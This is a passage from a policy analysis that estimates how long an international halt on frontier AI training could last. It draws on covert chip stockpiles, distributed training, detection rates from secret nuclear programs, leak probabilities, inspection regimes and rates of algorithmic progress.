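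Five sites of that size would hold 40,000 H100e. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, training across five copies raises the computation needed by about 40%, so they could match a 10^26 FLOP run in roughly 100 days. The chips would cost about $2 billion at Rahman's prices, much less than in the version with 4,706 sites, and the run would finish more than a year and a half sooner. Google has tested training across four regions, although with a far smaller model. This looks like the most serious threat from distributed training, and limits on tiny clusters would not prevent it. Defending against it means finding the missing chips or people who know about them.

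Distributed training also makes dispersing declared chips a weaker safeguard against a country that openly withdraws from the halt, because large companies can already combine their sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained across more than one data center. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* found a much larger version technically feasible. Rahman describes that version as 23 big data centers with a combined 10 GW, joined by 4,800 km of fiber-optic cable. A country that withdrew could use its existing fiber in the same way. Ten sites of 100,000 H100e each might then reach 10^27 FLOP in six or seven weeks, even with Epoch AI's penalty for ten copies, while one site would need ten months. Dispersing chips within a country would therefore cause little delay unless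 inspectors also controlled the links between the sites and could keep those links slow after the owner told the inspectors to leave.

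## How long a secret project is likely to stay secret

A covert project that divides its chips among a few medium-sized sites could probably avoid being detected through satellite images and power records. But people would still have to buy the chips, fit out the buildings and train the model, and the longer the project runs, the more likely it is that one of them will make a revealing mistake or tell someone about it.

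### From a yearly chance to a chance of staying hidden

Let *h* be the chance that outsiders discover the project in any one year. If *h* never changes, and surviving one year does not affect the next, the chance that the project is still secret after *t* years is:

*chance of staying hidden = (1 − h)^t*

| Chance of discovery per year | Still hidden after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
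|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 40% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |

A project's chance of staying secret depends as much on its length as on the yearly chance of discovery. If that yearly chance is 20%, outsiders have only a 6% chance of discovering a project during a 100-day training run. Most of the risk of discovery comes from the year or more of preparation and from whatever the project does after training. A government that wants one banned model is therefore much harder to catch than one that wants to keep improving its models for a decade. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the AI Futures Project's scenario, reports the team's estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. A project using the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. With a 20% yearly chance of discovery, it would have about a one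 in nine chance of staying secret for ten years.

A constant rate is a simplification, because the risk changes over a project's life. It is probably highest while the project is buying chips and fitting out buildings, falls while the chips are running, and rises again once the government starts using the model. New technology can also raise or lower the risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a race between methods of detecting secret nuclear programs and technologies that make such programs easier. In this model, the risk over ten years is 26% with limited AI and 40% with more disruptive AI.

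Some projects hide better than others, so the simple formula, which applies one discovery rate to all of them, overstates the chance of catching the long-lived ones. Suppose half of all covert projects are careless and face a 40% chance of discovery each year, while the other half are careful and face 5%. The average is 22.5%, and if every project faced that rate, only 8% would last ten years. In the mixed group, 30% would last, almost all of them careful. Several years without a discovery are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

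### Six covert weapons programs

The best evidence about *h* comes from secret weapons programs. Some of the dates below are approximate, and intelligence agencies may have known about some programs earlier than they admitted.

| Program | Work began | Outsiders identified it | Years hidden | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona reactor, Israel | 1958 | 1960 | 2 | Aerial photographs and informants |
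| Soviet biological weapons, expanded after the 1972 ban | 1973 | 1989 | 16 | A defector |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment with magnets | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | A defector, then inspectors |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 2000 | 2002 | 2 | An exile group and satellite images |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Satellite images, then photographs from inside |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | About 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Satellite images and other intelligence |

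These six programs stayed hidden for a combined 38 years before outsiders discovered them all. Six discoveries in 38 years is a rate of about 16% a year. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 6% to 31%.

The result also depends on which date counts as a program's start. Iran began working on centrifuges in 1985, and counting from then instead of from construction at Natanz lowers the rate to 11%. For the three programs that began after 1991, the rate is 27%. Detection may have improved, but Iran and Syria were also among the most closely watched countries in the world.

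*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* uses a higher figure, a roughly 90% chance of detection, citing assessments by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. That is equivalent to 21% a year if it covers ten years, or 37% a year if it covers five.

Satellites helped in several of these cases, but they often left analysts unsure what they were seeing. American analysts had noticed the Syrian building well before anyone could say what was in it. Israeli agents found out in 2007 by copying photographs from a Syrian official's computer. Tracking purchases was less reliable. Western governments were watching for centrifuge parts in the 1980s and largely missed Iraq's magnets because they considered electromagnetic enrichment obsolete.

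### Programs that nobody found

A list of discovered programs leaves out any that stayed secret, so it overstates the chance of discovery. If there were also two undiscovered programs that lasted ten years each, the total would be 58 years, still with six discoveries, and the discovery rate would fall from 16% to 10% a year. A larger sample would help a little. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* lists 253 sensitive nuclear plants built between 1939 and 2012 and marks those that governments may have built in secret, but it too can include only plants that eventually became known.

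*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* gives some reasons to think that few nuclear programs have stayed secret permanently. A bomb can't deter countries that don't know about it, and new leaders sometimes reveal programs that earlier leaders hid. South Africa, for example, announced in 1993 that it had built six bombs and dismantled them. The paper also finds that IAEA safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared sites before the 1990s because they focused on declared ones. It adds that the programs with missed sites all ended or became known before they produced a weapon.

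The first of these reasons is much weaker for AI. A government could use a secret model for research, hacking or military planning without telling its rivals, and would lose much of the benefit if it told them.

### What is different about AI

Nuclear work leaves traces that are very hard to remove. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at a workshop in Tehran for months while it renovated the building, but the inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. A covert AI project could truck its chips away and leave only cables in an empty hall. But the difference is smaller when nobody knows where to look. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, a 2016 review, found that no country had deployed a robust system for detecting secret nuclear work from its traces in the environment, partly because of high costs and simple countermeasures.

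A more important difference is that an AI project can start with finished equipment, whereas Iraq, Iran and Syria all had to build industrial plants to make their nuclear material. According to the US National Academies, a country that already has nuclear weapons can cheat more simply, by moving some of them to a secret site and giving a false declaration. A government with a large stock of chips is in a similar position. If it keeps 29,000 H100e out of the registry, it can skip most of the stages at which outsiders caught the earlier programs.

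A project that has to buy its chips is more likely to be discovered. At the prices in Rahman's simulation, 29,000 H100e would cost about $1.5 billion. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. Public allegations cover nearly 300,000 of these, so a little under half of the smuggled computing power was discovered within a few years. But most of these discoveries came after the chips had arrived, and they seldom revealed where the chips were running, which makes the rate less encouraging for a halt.

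### How many people would know

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* counted the contributors that developers list for their models, which gives a rough idea of how many research staff a covert project might need.

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft staff) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini | 712 | 1,254 |

A covert project could manage with fewer people because it could copy published methods, skip building a product, and use existing AI systems to write much of its code. For a site with 29,000 H100e, a reasonable guess is 150 to 250 people: 50 to 100 researchers and engineers, about 50 people to run and guard the site, and 50 to 100 officials, buyers and suppliers who know enough to be suspicious. Several hundred builders and electricians might also work there believing it was an ordinary data center. Splitting the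 project among five sites would add technicians and guards but few researchers.

If each person has the same small chance of disclosing the project in a year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is:

*yearly chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − chance per person)^(number of people)*

| People who know | If 1 in 1,000 discloses it each year | If 1 in 10,000 does |
|---|---|---|
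| 50 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 18% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |

Secretive governments seem to achieve leak rates at least as low as those in the right-hand column. The Soviet biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people, yet no senior scientist defected until Vladimir Pasechnik did in 1989. China's secret EUV project ran for about six years before people told Reuters about it. If 3,000 people worked on it, that is one public leak in 18,000 person-years. The true rate could be higher, because most of them knew only their own part and foreign agencies may have learned of the project sooner. Even so, a state project with 200 carefully chosen people could plausibly go many years without a leak.

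AI could further reduce the number of people a secret project needs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that automating research would weaken every verification method that relies on people, though it expects a project would still need leaders and maintenance staff. It also suggests training AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A covert project could remove that training, but the people who removed it would then also know about the violation.

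### Catching a company

Whistleblower rewards, interviews, financial intelligence and short-notice inspections target people and money directly. All four work much better against a company whose government wants to enforce the halt.

Rewards for whistleblowers are probably the best value. The US Securities and Exchange Commission paid whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, under a program that gives them 10% to 30% of the fines their information helps to collect. A government enforcing a halt could apply the same formula to the value of the chips it seizes, so a 10% reward on $1.5 billion worth of chips would be $150 million. If rewards raised each insider's chance of disclosing a project to 1 in 200 per year, a project with 200 insiders would face a 63% chance of a leak every year.

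Other methods would also make a secret project harder to hide. Investigators can question employees under threat of prosecution, and few engineers would risk prison to protect an employer's training run. Rahman recommends forensic accounting, because a company has to explain large payments to its banks, auditors and investors. Police with a warrant can search a building the same day, without another country's agreement. Resellers and distributors are the weak point. US rules already require exporters to trace the final users of their chips, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that enforcement gaps remain among these middlemen.

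For a company running a secret project in a country that enforces the halt seriously, a 40% or higher chance of discovery each year seems a reasonable estimate. Few companies would accept that risk for a project lasting several years, though one planning a single quick run might.

### Catching a state

A state can punish disclosure, and it controls the police, the banks and the border. Rewards mean little to an engineer who cannot leave the country or whose family would suffer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that all relevant employees regularly visit a building controlled by the inspectors, where each could speak privately. Every visit would last the same time, so nobody could tell who had talked. Whistleblowers could also receive asylum.

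Deciding who has to come is difficult. A government would leave a covert project's staff off the list. Inspectors could look for gaps by comparing the list with research papers and social media, since a well-known AI researcher who stops publishing and has no visible job would stand out. That would work best in the first years of a halt, while most of the skilled people are still known abroad, because a government could later train new ones in secret.

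States also watch their own staff. After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, the US National Security Agency began treating every employee as a possible risk, monitoring them for unusual activity and requiring two people to approve sensitive steps, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. A covert AI project would presumably take these precautions from the start.

Interviews have a poor record of exposing secret projects when officials have prepared a story. When American scientists first visited Dimona in May 1961, its director told them the reactor would give Israel experience for a future nuclear power program, according to Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb*. Israel kept up the cover story through years of visits, and most historians think it had a bomb by 1967. Soviet officials denied everything when American and British experts toured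 their biological sites in 1991, although Pasechnik had already described the program. Interviewing many junior employees and comparing their accounts is more useful than questioning those in charge.

Financial intelligence is also weaker, because a government can pay through secret budgets and order its banks not to report. It still has some value when the sellers are abroad. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that only two include financial intelligence, while six include challenge inspections.

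Such inspections can work very well. In June 1991, inspectors looking for Iraq's enrichment magnets photographed them leaving a military base on trucks while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. But Iraq had just lost a war and could hardly refuse. When the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had the right to demand challenge inspections since 1997, but none did in the first 25 years, partly because a false accusation is embarrassing and invites retaliation. The right to inspect still has some deterrent effect, but a halt should not depend on governments using it often.

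That leaves espionage, which needs no cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, leaks and interviews as highly feasible and available within a year. AI projects may also be unusually easy to spy on. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a study that found serious weaknesses in America's new data centers. During a halt, such weaknesses would help China check on the United States. A small military site with no internet connection would be harder to spy on.

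The best estimate seems to be that a capable state's secret project has a 10% to 20% chance of being discovered each year. The historical rate of 16% is within that range. Better intelligence and the treaty's inspections should raise the figure, while cases missing from the historical record, smaller staffs and the lack of radioactive traces should lower it. At 15% a year, a project has a 72% chance of staying hidden for two years, 44% for five years and 20% for ten. If the state already owns the chips and needs only one or two hundred people, the yearly chance of discovery is probably closer to 10%.

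### Suspicion, proof and agreed action

A secret project can continue after it is discovered, because other governments that suspect a violation still have to prove it well enough to convince their partners and then agree on what to do. The Iranian enrichment program shows how long this can take.

| Date | Event | Time since exposure |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | An exile group publicly identifies Natanz | – |
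| February 2003 | IAEA officials visit and see centrifuges | 6 months |
| November 2003 | The IAEA reports that Iran breached its obligations | 15 months |
| September 2005 | The IAEA's board formally finds Iran in noncompliance | 3 years, 1 month |
| December 2006 | The UN Security Council imposes sanctions | 4 years, 4 months |

Confirming the suspicions about Iran took about a year, but agreeing on sanctions took another three. In the meantime, Iran suspended enrichment for about two years under a deal with Britain, France and Germany, then resumed it in 2006, before the sanctions. A covert AI project could complete 15 training runs of 100 days each in the time between the exposure of Natanz and the first sanctions.

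One government acting alone can move much faster. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor in September 2007, about six months after it obtained the photographs. The IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor. An attack on a site in China or the United States would be far more dangerous, so the slower route is more relevant to a halt involving those two countries.

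Proving a violation could also take longer for AI than for uranium enrichment. An enrichment plant has few innocent explanations, but an undeclared data center might house a bank's computers or run an older AI model. Rahman points out that even after inspectors find one site of a distributed project, they may be unable to show that it was part of a banned training run. A halt could reduce this problem by making any unregistered cluster a violation, as the MIRI draft does. Inspectors would then only have to prove that the chips were there.

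Early discovery gives governments more options, as the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* argues in the case of Israel's bomb. They may have a year or more to negotiate, block deliveries or demand an inspection if they learn of a project while it is still collecting chips, but only 50 days if they learn of it halfway through a 100-day training run. Members could save months by agreeing in advance what evidence is enough to act on, and by treating a refusal to admit inspectors as a violation. They would still have to carry out the agreed response, possibly against one of the two most powerful countries in the world.

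## Estimating how many years a halt could hold

In the technical sense, a halt lasts until somebody can train a dangerous model despite it. To estimate when that will happen, an assessor calculates how much training a covert project could do with its hidden chips, adjusts for yearly improvements in training methods, and compares the result with the level of training thought dangerous. The calculation is simple, but two of its inputs are little better than guesses.

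### The calculation

*equivalent FLOP = hidden H100e × FLOP per second × utilization × distribution efficiency × seconds × improvement in methods*

"Equivalent" here means the amount of training needed to produce the same model in a single data center with the methods of December 2026. If each H100e performs 10^15 FLOP per second, utilization is 40%, and splitting the work among sites makes it 40% as effective (about what Rahman's simulation gives for 34 small sites), each hidden H100e does the equivalent of 5×10^21 FLOP in a year. A one-year run then gives a project with 10,000 H100e 5×10^25 FLOP and one with 500,000 H100e 2.5×10^27, before counting any improvement in methods.

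The hidden stock shrinks as chips fail and grows if the project can get more:

*hidden H100e after t years = starting stock × (1 − share lost each year)^t + working chips added since*

Chip failures matter little. Even at 9% a year, the highest failure rate that Meta's data support, a project would lose 38% of its chips in five years. Methods improving at 3× a year would make up for that loss in about five months.

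If the stock stays roughly constant, the time before a one-year run could reach the dangerous level is:

*years until the run can start = log(dangerous level ÷ equivalent FLOP in the first year) ÷ log(yearly improvement)*

| Dangerous level (equivalent FLOP) | 10,000 H100e, 3× a year | 10,000 H100e, 1.5× a year | 500,000 H100e, 3× a year | 500,000 H100e, 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 0.6 years | 1.7 years | At once | At once |
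| 10^27 | 2.7 years | 7.4 years | At once | At once |
| 10^28 | 4.8 years | 13 years | 1.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 10^29 | 6.9 years | 19 years | 3.3 years | 9.1 years |
| 10^30 | 9.0 years | 24 years | 5.4 years | 15 years |

The run then takes another year. Each tenfold rise in the dangerous level adds about two years if methods improve at 3× a year, and almost six years at 1.5×. When progress is slow, a project could finish slightly sooner than the table suggests by starting earlier and training for longer. At 1.5× a year, the best training length is about two and a half years, which would finish about nine months sooner than waiting to do a one-year run.

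### Where the dangerous level might lie

Nobody knows how much training compute would produce a dangerous model. It is presumably more than was used to train the models already in use, since otherwise a training halt would come too late. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used at most 10^26 FLOP, and Nesov guesses that a run planned for January will use 1.5×10^27. Epoch AI projected about ten notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

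Forecasts of when dangerous AI will arrive can be used to make a rough estimate of the dangerous level. The AI Futures Project expects companies to build AI that is smarter than people within one to ten years. In the comments on the project's announcement of its AI 2040 scenario, a team member gave a median date of 2028 or 2029, without defining the milestone. Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year and methods have been improving about threefold, so equivalent FLOP rises about 15-fold a year. From 10^27 equivalent FLOP now, that trend reaches 10^28 in ten months, 10^29 in 20 months and 10^30 in two and a half years. A date in 2028 or 2029 therefore implies a dangerous level of roughly 10^29 to 10^30.

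This conversion is crude and assumes that the trends continue and that capability closely follows equivalent FLOP. But 10^29 seems a reasonable central value, with 10^28 and 10^30 as alternatives. A government working openly could reach 10^29 without better methods. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a US national project could carry out a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027.

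The level could also be much lower than any trend suggests. A common estimate is that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations per second, or 6×10^23 in its first 20 years. That is less than the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. Nobody knows how to train an AI system that efficiently, and the estimate leaves out what evolution contributed before birth. Still, the comparison is a reason not to treat even a very strict compute threshold as permanently safe.

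### How fast methods improve

Over five years, progress of 3× a year makes each FLOP 243 times as effective, compared with 7.6 times for progress of 1.5× a year. The project with 10,000 hidden H100e could then do the equivalent of 1.2×10^28 FLOP a year in the first case and 3.8×10^26 in the second.

The higher rate is close to the best-known historical measurement. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of 2.8× a year. The 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3× to 1.8× a year.

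*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examines where these gains came from. Ho's figures imply a 22,000-fold improvement over the period. Gundlach's group tested the main innovations on small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Most of the gain they eventually explained came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Small models have therefore improved much more slowly than the 22,000-fold figure suggests.

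Progress that depends on scale favors a halt, because a project with few chips would benefit less from new methods than a frontier developer does. A commenter on the AI 2040 announcement put the share of algorithmic progress that depends on scale at about 90%, without citing a source. This could mean that new methods are worth more in large runs, which Gundlach and colleagues found for some methods, or that researchers need large runs to discover and test them. If researchers do need large runs, a training halt would automatically slow research by stopping those experiments, but there is less evidence on this point.

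Both studies use data that end in 2023, before AI agents did much research. Amodei's account of a drastic speed-up since the summer of 2026 suggests the current rate could be well above 3×.

### What could keep methods improving during a halt

Some progress would continue even if every large training run stopped. MIRI's draft leaves small runs legal, and researchers who publish what they learn from them would also help covert projects. Methods also spread when people change jobs and when hackers steal them.

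Stealing a model would directly save a project only the computation that the original developer spent on it. Stealing a model trained with 10^27 FLOP would save 1% of the work if the dangerous level is 10^29 FLOP, but could save half if the level is 2×10^27. A project can also train on a stronger model's outputs, which developers call distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers, along with export controls. During a halt, distillation would help a lagging developer catch up with the best existing models, but those models would not improve.

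The existing models are more worrying as researchers. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are working toward AI that improves itself while warning of the dangers. Anyone with a copy of a good research model and a few thousand chips could keep it looking for better training methods. The model would still have to test its ideas, and chips used for experiments would be unavailable for the main run. A project that gave half of its chips to research would halve the size of its run. If its training methods improved 3× a year, it would recover that loss in under eight months.

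There are few public guesses about how fast a covert project would progress on its own. In the AI 2040 discussion, a team member imagined a project with 100,000 GPUs that improved its methods by "an OOM or two" (10 to 100 times) between 2030 and 2040, or 1.3× to 1.6× a year. Rahman independently assumed 1.5× in a simulation of a halt. Neither figure was measured, and both apply only if the rest of the world has more or less stopped contributing. A rate of 2× a year seems a sensible central estimate for a halt with some research limits, because some research would get past the limits and AI agents would partly replace the missing researchers.

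### Limiting research as well as chips

The numbers above support restricting research, because if somebody publishes an efficient enough method, governments can no longer prevent dangerous training by watching large data centers. One commenter on the AI 2040 plan made this argument. The transformer and most of the ideas behind it came from a freely published Google paper, so a halt that stops the sharing of ideas would slow the whole field. The commenter would let only researchers with security clearances see advanced work, post Chinese officials in American labs and American officials in Chinese ones, and ideally close the labs and forbid anyone to fund new ones. The United States has used similar laws to keep military radar and nuclear weapon designs secret for decades.

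Opponents have good practical arguments. Another commenter recalled that the United States tried and failed to control cryptography exports in the 1990s. Restrictions on speech would also make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is and whether safety claims are true. If the United States kept its research from China, China would probably spend more on its own. If officials from both countries sat in every lab, both governments would learn of a very efficient method at the same time and could each use it secretly. This kind of secrecy would therefore protect much better against companies and terrorists than against the governments that enforce it.

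Regulators may also be unable to do the job. One critic imagined an Indian company whose new training data make its models subtly more capable. The company's regulator approves the paper, American officials spend months working out what happened, and by then several rivals have copied the idea. This critic doubts that such oversight could slow progress by more than half. If slowing by half means half as many improvements in the same time, it would still be a very large benefit, reducing progress from 3× a year to 1.7×, or from a factor of 243 over five years to 16.

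The AI 2040 plan takes nearly the opposite approach and would make all AI research public, on the theory that companies won't invest much in discoveries they have to give away. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* adds that open research would let people notice frightening results and stop pursuing them. But one of the plan's authors has reportedly conceded that most of the slowing would have to come from regulation rather than publication. Publishing everything also seems a poor fit for a training halt, because covert projects could use each improvement while legal developers could not.

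Limiting experiments may be more practical than limiting speech, because officials can audit chip-hours and would not have to judge which ideas are dangerous. In Dean and Larsen's example of their auditing proposal, a company cuts the share of its computation used to make models more capable from 66% to 20%. A halt could set the share much lower. Research on more efficient chips is another candidate for limits. A covert project could not easily buy the new chips, but if the halt collapsed, everyone else could, and the race would resume faster than before.

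### The covert-project analysis behind AI 2040

The AI 2040 scenario's supplement on covert projects is the most detailed public estimate of how many chips a state could hide. It assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before a deal and that both sides are competent. Under those assumptions, the 80% interval for what China could acquire without the United States getting unambiguous evidence is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity. The median is about 1.5 million H100e, out of the scenario's projected world total of 200 million at the start of 2029. The 98.5% figure for the share of chips that inspectors could locate corresponds to the upper end of that interval.

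That median does not account for the chance that somebody discovers the project later. The covert Chinese project in one branch of the scenario has about 500,000 H100e. In a podcast summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox similarly report that about 99% of AI computing capacity is in large data centers that governments could declare, and that a project using smuggled chips could not keep up.

The covert project would be slow mainly because it has few chips. In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100e go to AI research, so legal developers have some 200 times as many chips for research as the covert project does. By one reader's account of the branch, the project needs until about 2044 to reach superintelligence. The same reader was baffled that a year's work would take it more than a decade. Without a deal, companies in the scenario would reach superintelligence in 2031, about a year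 after the pause takes full effect, and the plan's rules would let the covert project read nearly all of their research.

The authors answered that the companies' year of work uses an enormous number of chips, and that a covert project can use the methods they publish but not their chips. This is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on how well a project can substitute methods for chips. If progress were strictly proportional to chips, a year's work would take the project two centuries. The authors' estimate of about a decade already assumes that the project makes up most of the gap in other ways. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

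The more important problem for a training halt is that the covert project's rivals would not be improving their AI, so any progress it made would give it a lead. In AI 2040, legal AI keeps improving, and a covert project has to advance just to keep up. Responding to a critic who suggested dismantling the world's chip factories instead, a team member acknowledged that a hidden stock of 100,000 GPUs would give a country little advantage under Plan A but might be decisive in a world that had given up advanced computing. By 2040, such a project could be only a few years from fully automating AI research. The formula above gives a similar answer. The project would start at 5×10^26 FLOP a year and, after making its methods 10 to 100 times better, reach 5×10^27 to 5×10^28.

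The critic was less worried about covert projects because countries that had blown up their own chip factories would clearly be serious, so neither the United States nor China would want to risk being caught. The critic gave spies a better than 70% chance of finding a project, which other countries would then bomb. Even a successful project would have few robots or data centers to take over, and would have to build an army in plain sight. The critic also thought most GPUs would break within about five years.

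The last point is probably wrong, since even the most pessimistic reading of Meta's data leaves 62% of chips working after five years. The point about robots and data centers is better, since it means that a world with less computing has more time to react after a dangerous model exists. Another reader made a sensible objection to the argument about fear. Two governments that both fear AI may still each want a slightly stronger model than the other, so fear makes the agreed limit stricter but doesn't remove the temptation to exceed it.

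The plan is more confident about the later years. It expects AI to produce good lie detectors and better monitoring, which would let governments rule out covert projects by 2040. One author put the chance of such lie detectors at about two-thirds, in a scenario with AI as good as top human experts. Under a training halt, governments would not have that AI, so they could not count on those inventions.

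### Three cases

The table applies the formula to three situations. All durations are the author's rounded calculations and include a year for the run. The first block gives each input's central value, with its range in brackets. The second shows how the answer changes when one input moves across its range and the others stay at their central values.

| | US and China both inside | China outside | Private evader |
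|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | | |
| H100e available | 300,000 (50,000–700,000) | 2 million (1–4 million) | 10,000 (1,000–30,000) |
| Yearly improvement in methods | 2× (1.5×–3×) | 3× (1.5×–3×) | 2× (1.5×–3×) |
| Dangerous level | 10^29 (10^28–10^30) | 10^29 (10^28–10^30) | 10^29 (10^28–10^30) |
| **Years until a dangerous model** | | | |
| Central estimate | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Varying the chips | 6–10 | 1.6–3 | 10–15 |
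| Varying the improvement | 5–11 | 2–4.5 | 8–20 |
| Varying the dangerous level | 4–10 | 0.4–4.5 | 9–15 |

#### The United States and China both inside

The main threat is that one of the two governments hides chips. The AI 2040 team puts the hidden share at 0.1% to 1.4%, which would be 50,000 to 700,000 of today's roughly 50 million H100 equivalents. The higher figure is close to Epoch AI's central estimate of the chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025.

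The result is a range of 4 to 11 years, with a central estimate of 7. The dangerous level and the rate of progress matter about equally, and both matter more than the number of hidden chips. Slowing progress from 3× a year to 2× adds more than two years, and slowing it further to 1.5× adds another four. Cutting the hidden stock from 700,000 to 50,000 H100e, which would take a huge inspection effort, adds less than four years. A dangerous model could arrive in two years if everything goes badly at once, and would take 21 if everything goes well.

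These figures assume that nobody finds the project. At a 15% chance of discovery per year, a project has about a one in three chance of staying secret for seven years, so the halt could easily outlast the first covert attempt. But a state with a few medium-sized sites would lose much less from distributing its training across them than the formula assumes, which would take roughly nine months off the central estimate.

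A halt's duration is also limited by how quickly a member could complete a large training run after openly withdrawing, and that time shrinks as training methods improve. If China had 2 million H100e and ran them all at 40% utilization, it would need about four years to reach 10^29 FLOP. If methods became twice as efficient each year, an equivalent run would take about six weeks after five years. The United States has most of the world's chips and could complete the run in under three months now. A halt that looks stable in its first year can therefore become fragile without anyone breaking a rule, unless members store or destroy chips as methods improve.

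Delaying a halt would shorten the time it could hold. In one more year, methods would improve about threefold and the world's stock of chips would grow about 2.5-fold. If states hid the same share of those chips, a covert project would start with 7.5 times the equivalent FLOP, and the central estimate would fall from seven years to four.

#### China outside

In this case, China would not need to hide its training, so it would lose no efficiency by distributing it across many sites. Chinese companies had about 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, counting smuggled chips, and 2 million is a cautious estimate for now. With no limits on Chinese research, methods could keep improving at close to the historical rate.

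The estimates range from about five months to four and a half years, with a central estimate of two years. They depend most, by far, on how much training compute is dangerous. If that level is 10^28 FLOP, China already has enough chips, and the only delay is the time the training run takes. The real delays could be somewhat longer, because China needs many of its chips for other work and its methods are not the best available. Ahmed reports that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind their competitors.

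Stronger chip controls help little once the stock is this large. If memory shortages limited Huawei to 154,000 H100e a year, its output would roughly replace the chips that fail each year at the 9% rate, so controls could hold China's stock steady but would not shrink it quickly. Letting in the 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong would bring the date forward by only about three months. Controls matter more over a longer period because they keep the stock from growing year after year. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* contrasts strict enforcement of chip controls, which a halt would need, with an approach that trades them away in deals with Beijing, and considers a middle path more likely than either.

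The coalition would also have no inspectors in China. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' computing without their cooperation. That would give the coalition some warning but no extra time. Once Chinese developers came close to the dangerous level, the coalition would have to choose between ending its own halt and using force.

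#### A company or other private group

A private evader in a country that enforces the halt could perhaps gather the equivalent of 10,000 H100s for around $500 million. The halt could hold against such an evader for 8 to 20 years, with a central estimate of 12. Algorithmic progress affects this estimate most, because a small project depends on better methods for nearly all of its growth.

A 40% yearly chance of discovery gives less protection than it appears to. No company could expect to hide for 12 years at that rate, but it could wait legally for ten years while methods improved, then buy chips and train for a year. That would take two years in all, with a 36% chance of staying secret throughout. Keeping chips in the registry for the whole period makes this difficult. The estimate is probably a little pessimistic in one respect, since small runs have gained less from new methods than large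 ones. But it leaves out the possibility of a breakthrough that would make a few hundred chips enough, which would benefit a private group most.

### How these ranges compare with published views

Estimates of how long a halt could last differ partly because people have different kinds of failure in mind.

| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | About 6 months | Time until China catches up if only the US pauses |
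| Scher and colleagues | A couple of years | Time until another country catches up if the US and China pause without enforcement elsewhere |
| *Introducing Plan A* | More than 10 years | Time until a state with 1.5% of the chips gains a decisive advantage |
| Lightcone staff member | 15–30 years | Delay from heavy limits on the supply of chips |
| Critic of Plan A | 10–20 years | Time to rebuild a dismantled chip industry and train advanced AI again |

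The first two estimates agree well with the estimate for a halt that China does not join, though they measure the time to reach the existing frontier. The third is longer than the central estimate for a halt that includes both countries, partly because it measures the time to gain a decisive advantage over legal developers who are still advancing.

Lightcone staff helped produce AI 2040, whose authors discussed it on the forum that Lightcone runs. The staff member's estimate of 15 to 30 years assumes that algorithmic research continues but that a chip shortage slows it substantially. In the central case, where both countries take part, the halt lasts 15 years only if methods improve by no more than about 35% a year. That is possible if research depends on large experiments, but AI research agents make it less plausible.

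The estimate of 10 to 20 years for rebuilding the industry fits what is known about lithography. China has spent years trying to reproduce machines that already exist elsewhere, and the task would be harder if all of those machines had been destroyed. Dismantling the factories is the only option here that would still protect people after the agreement failed.

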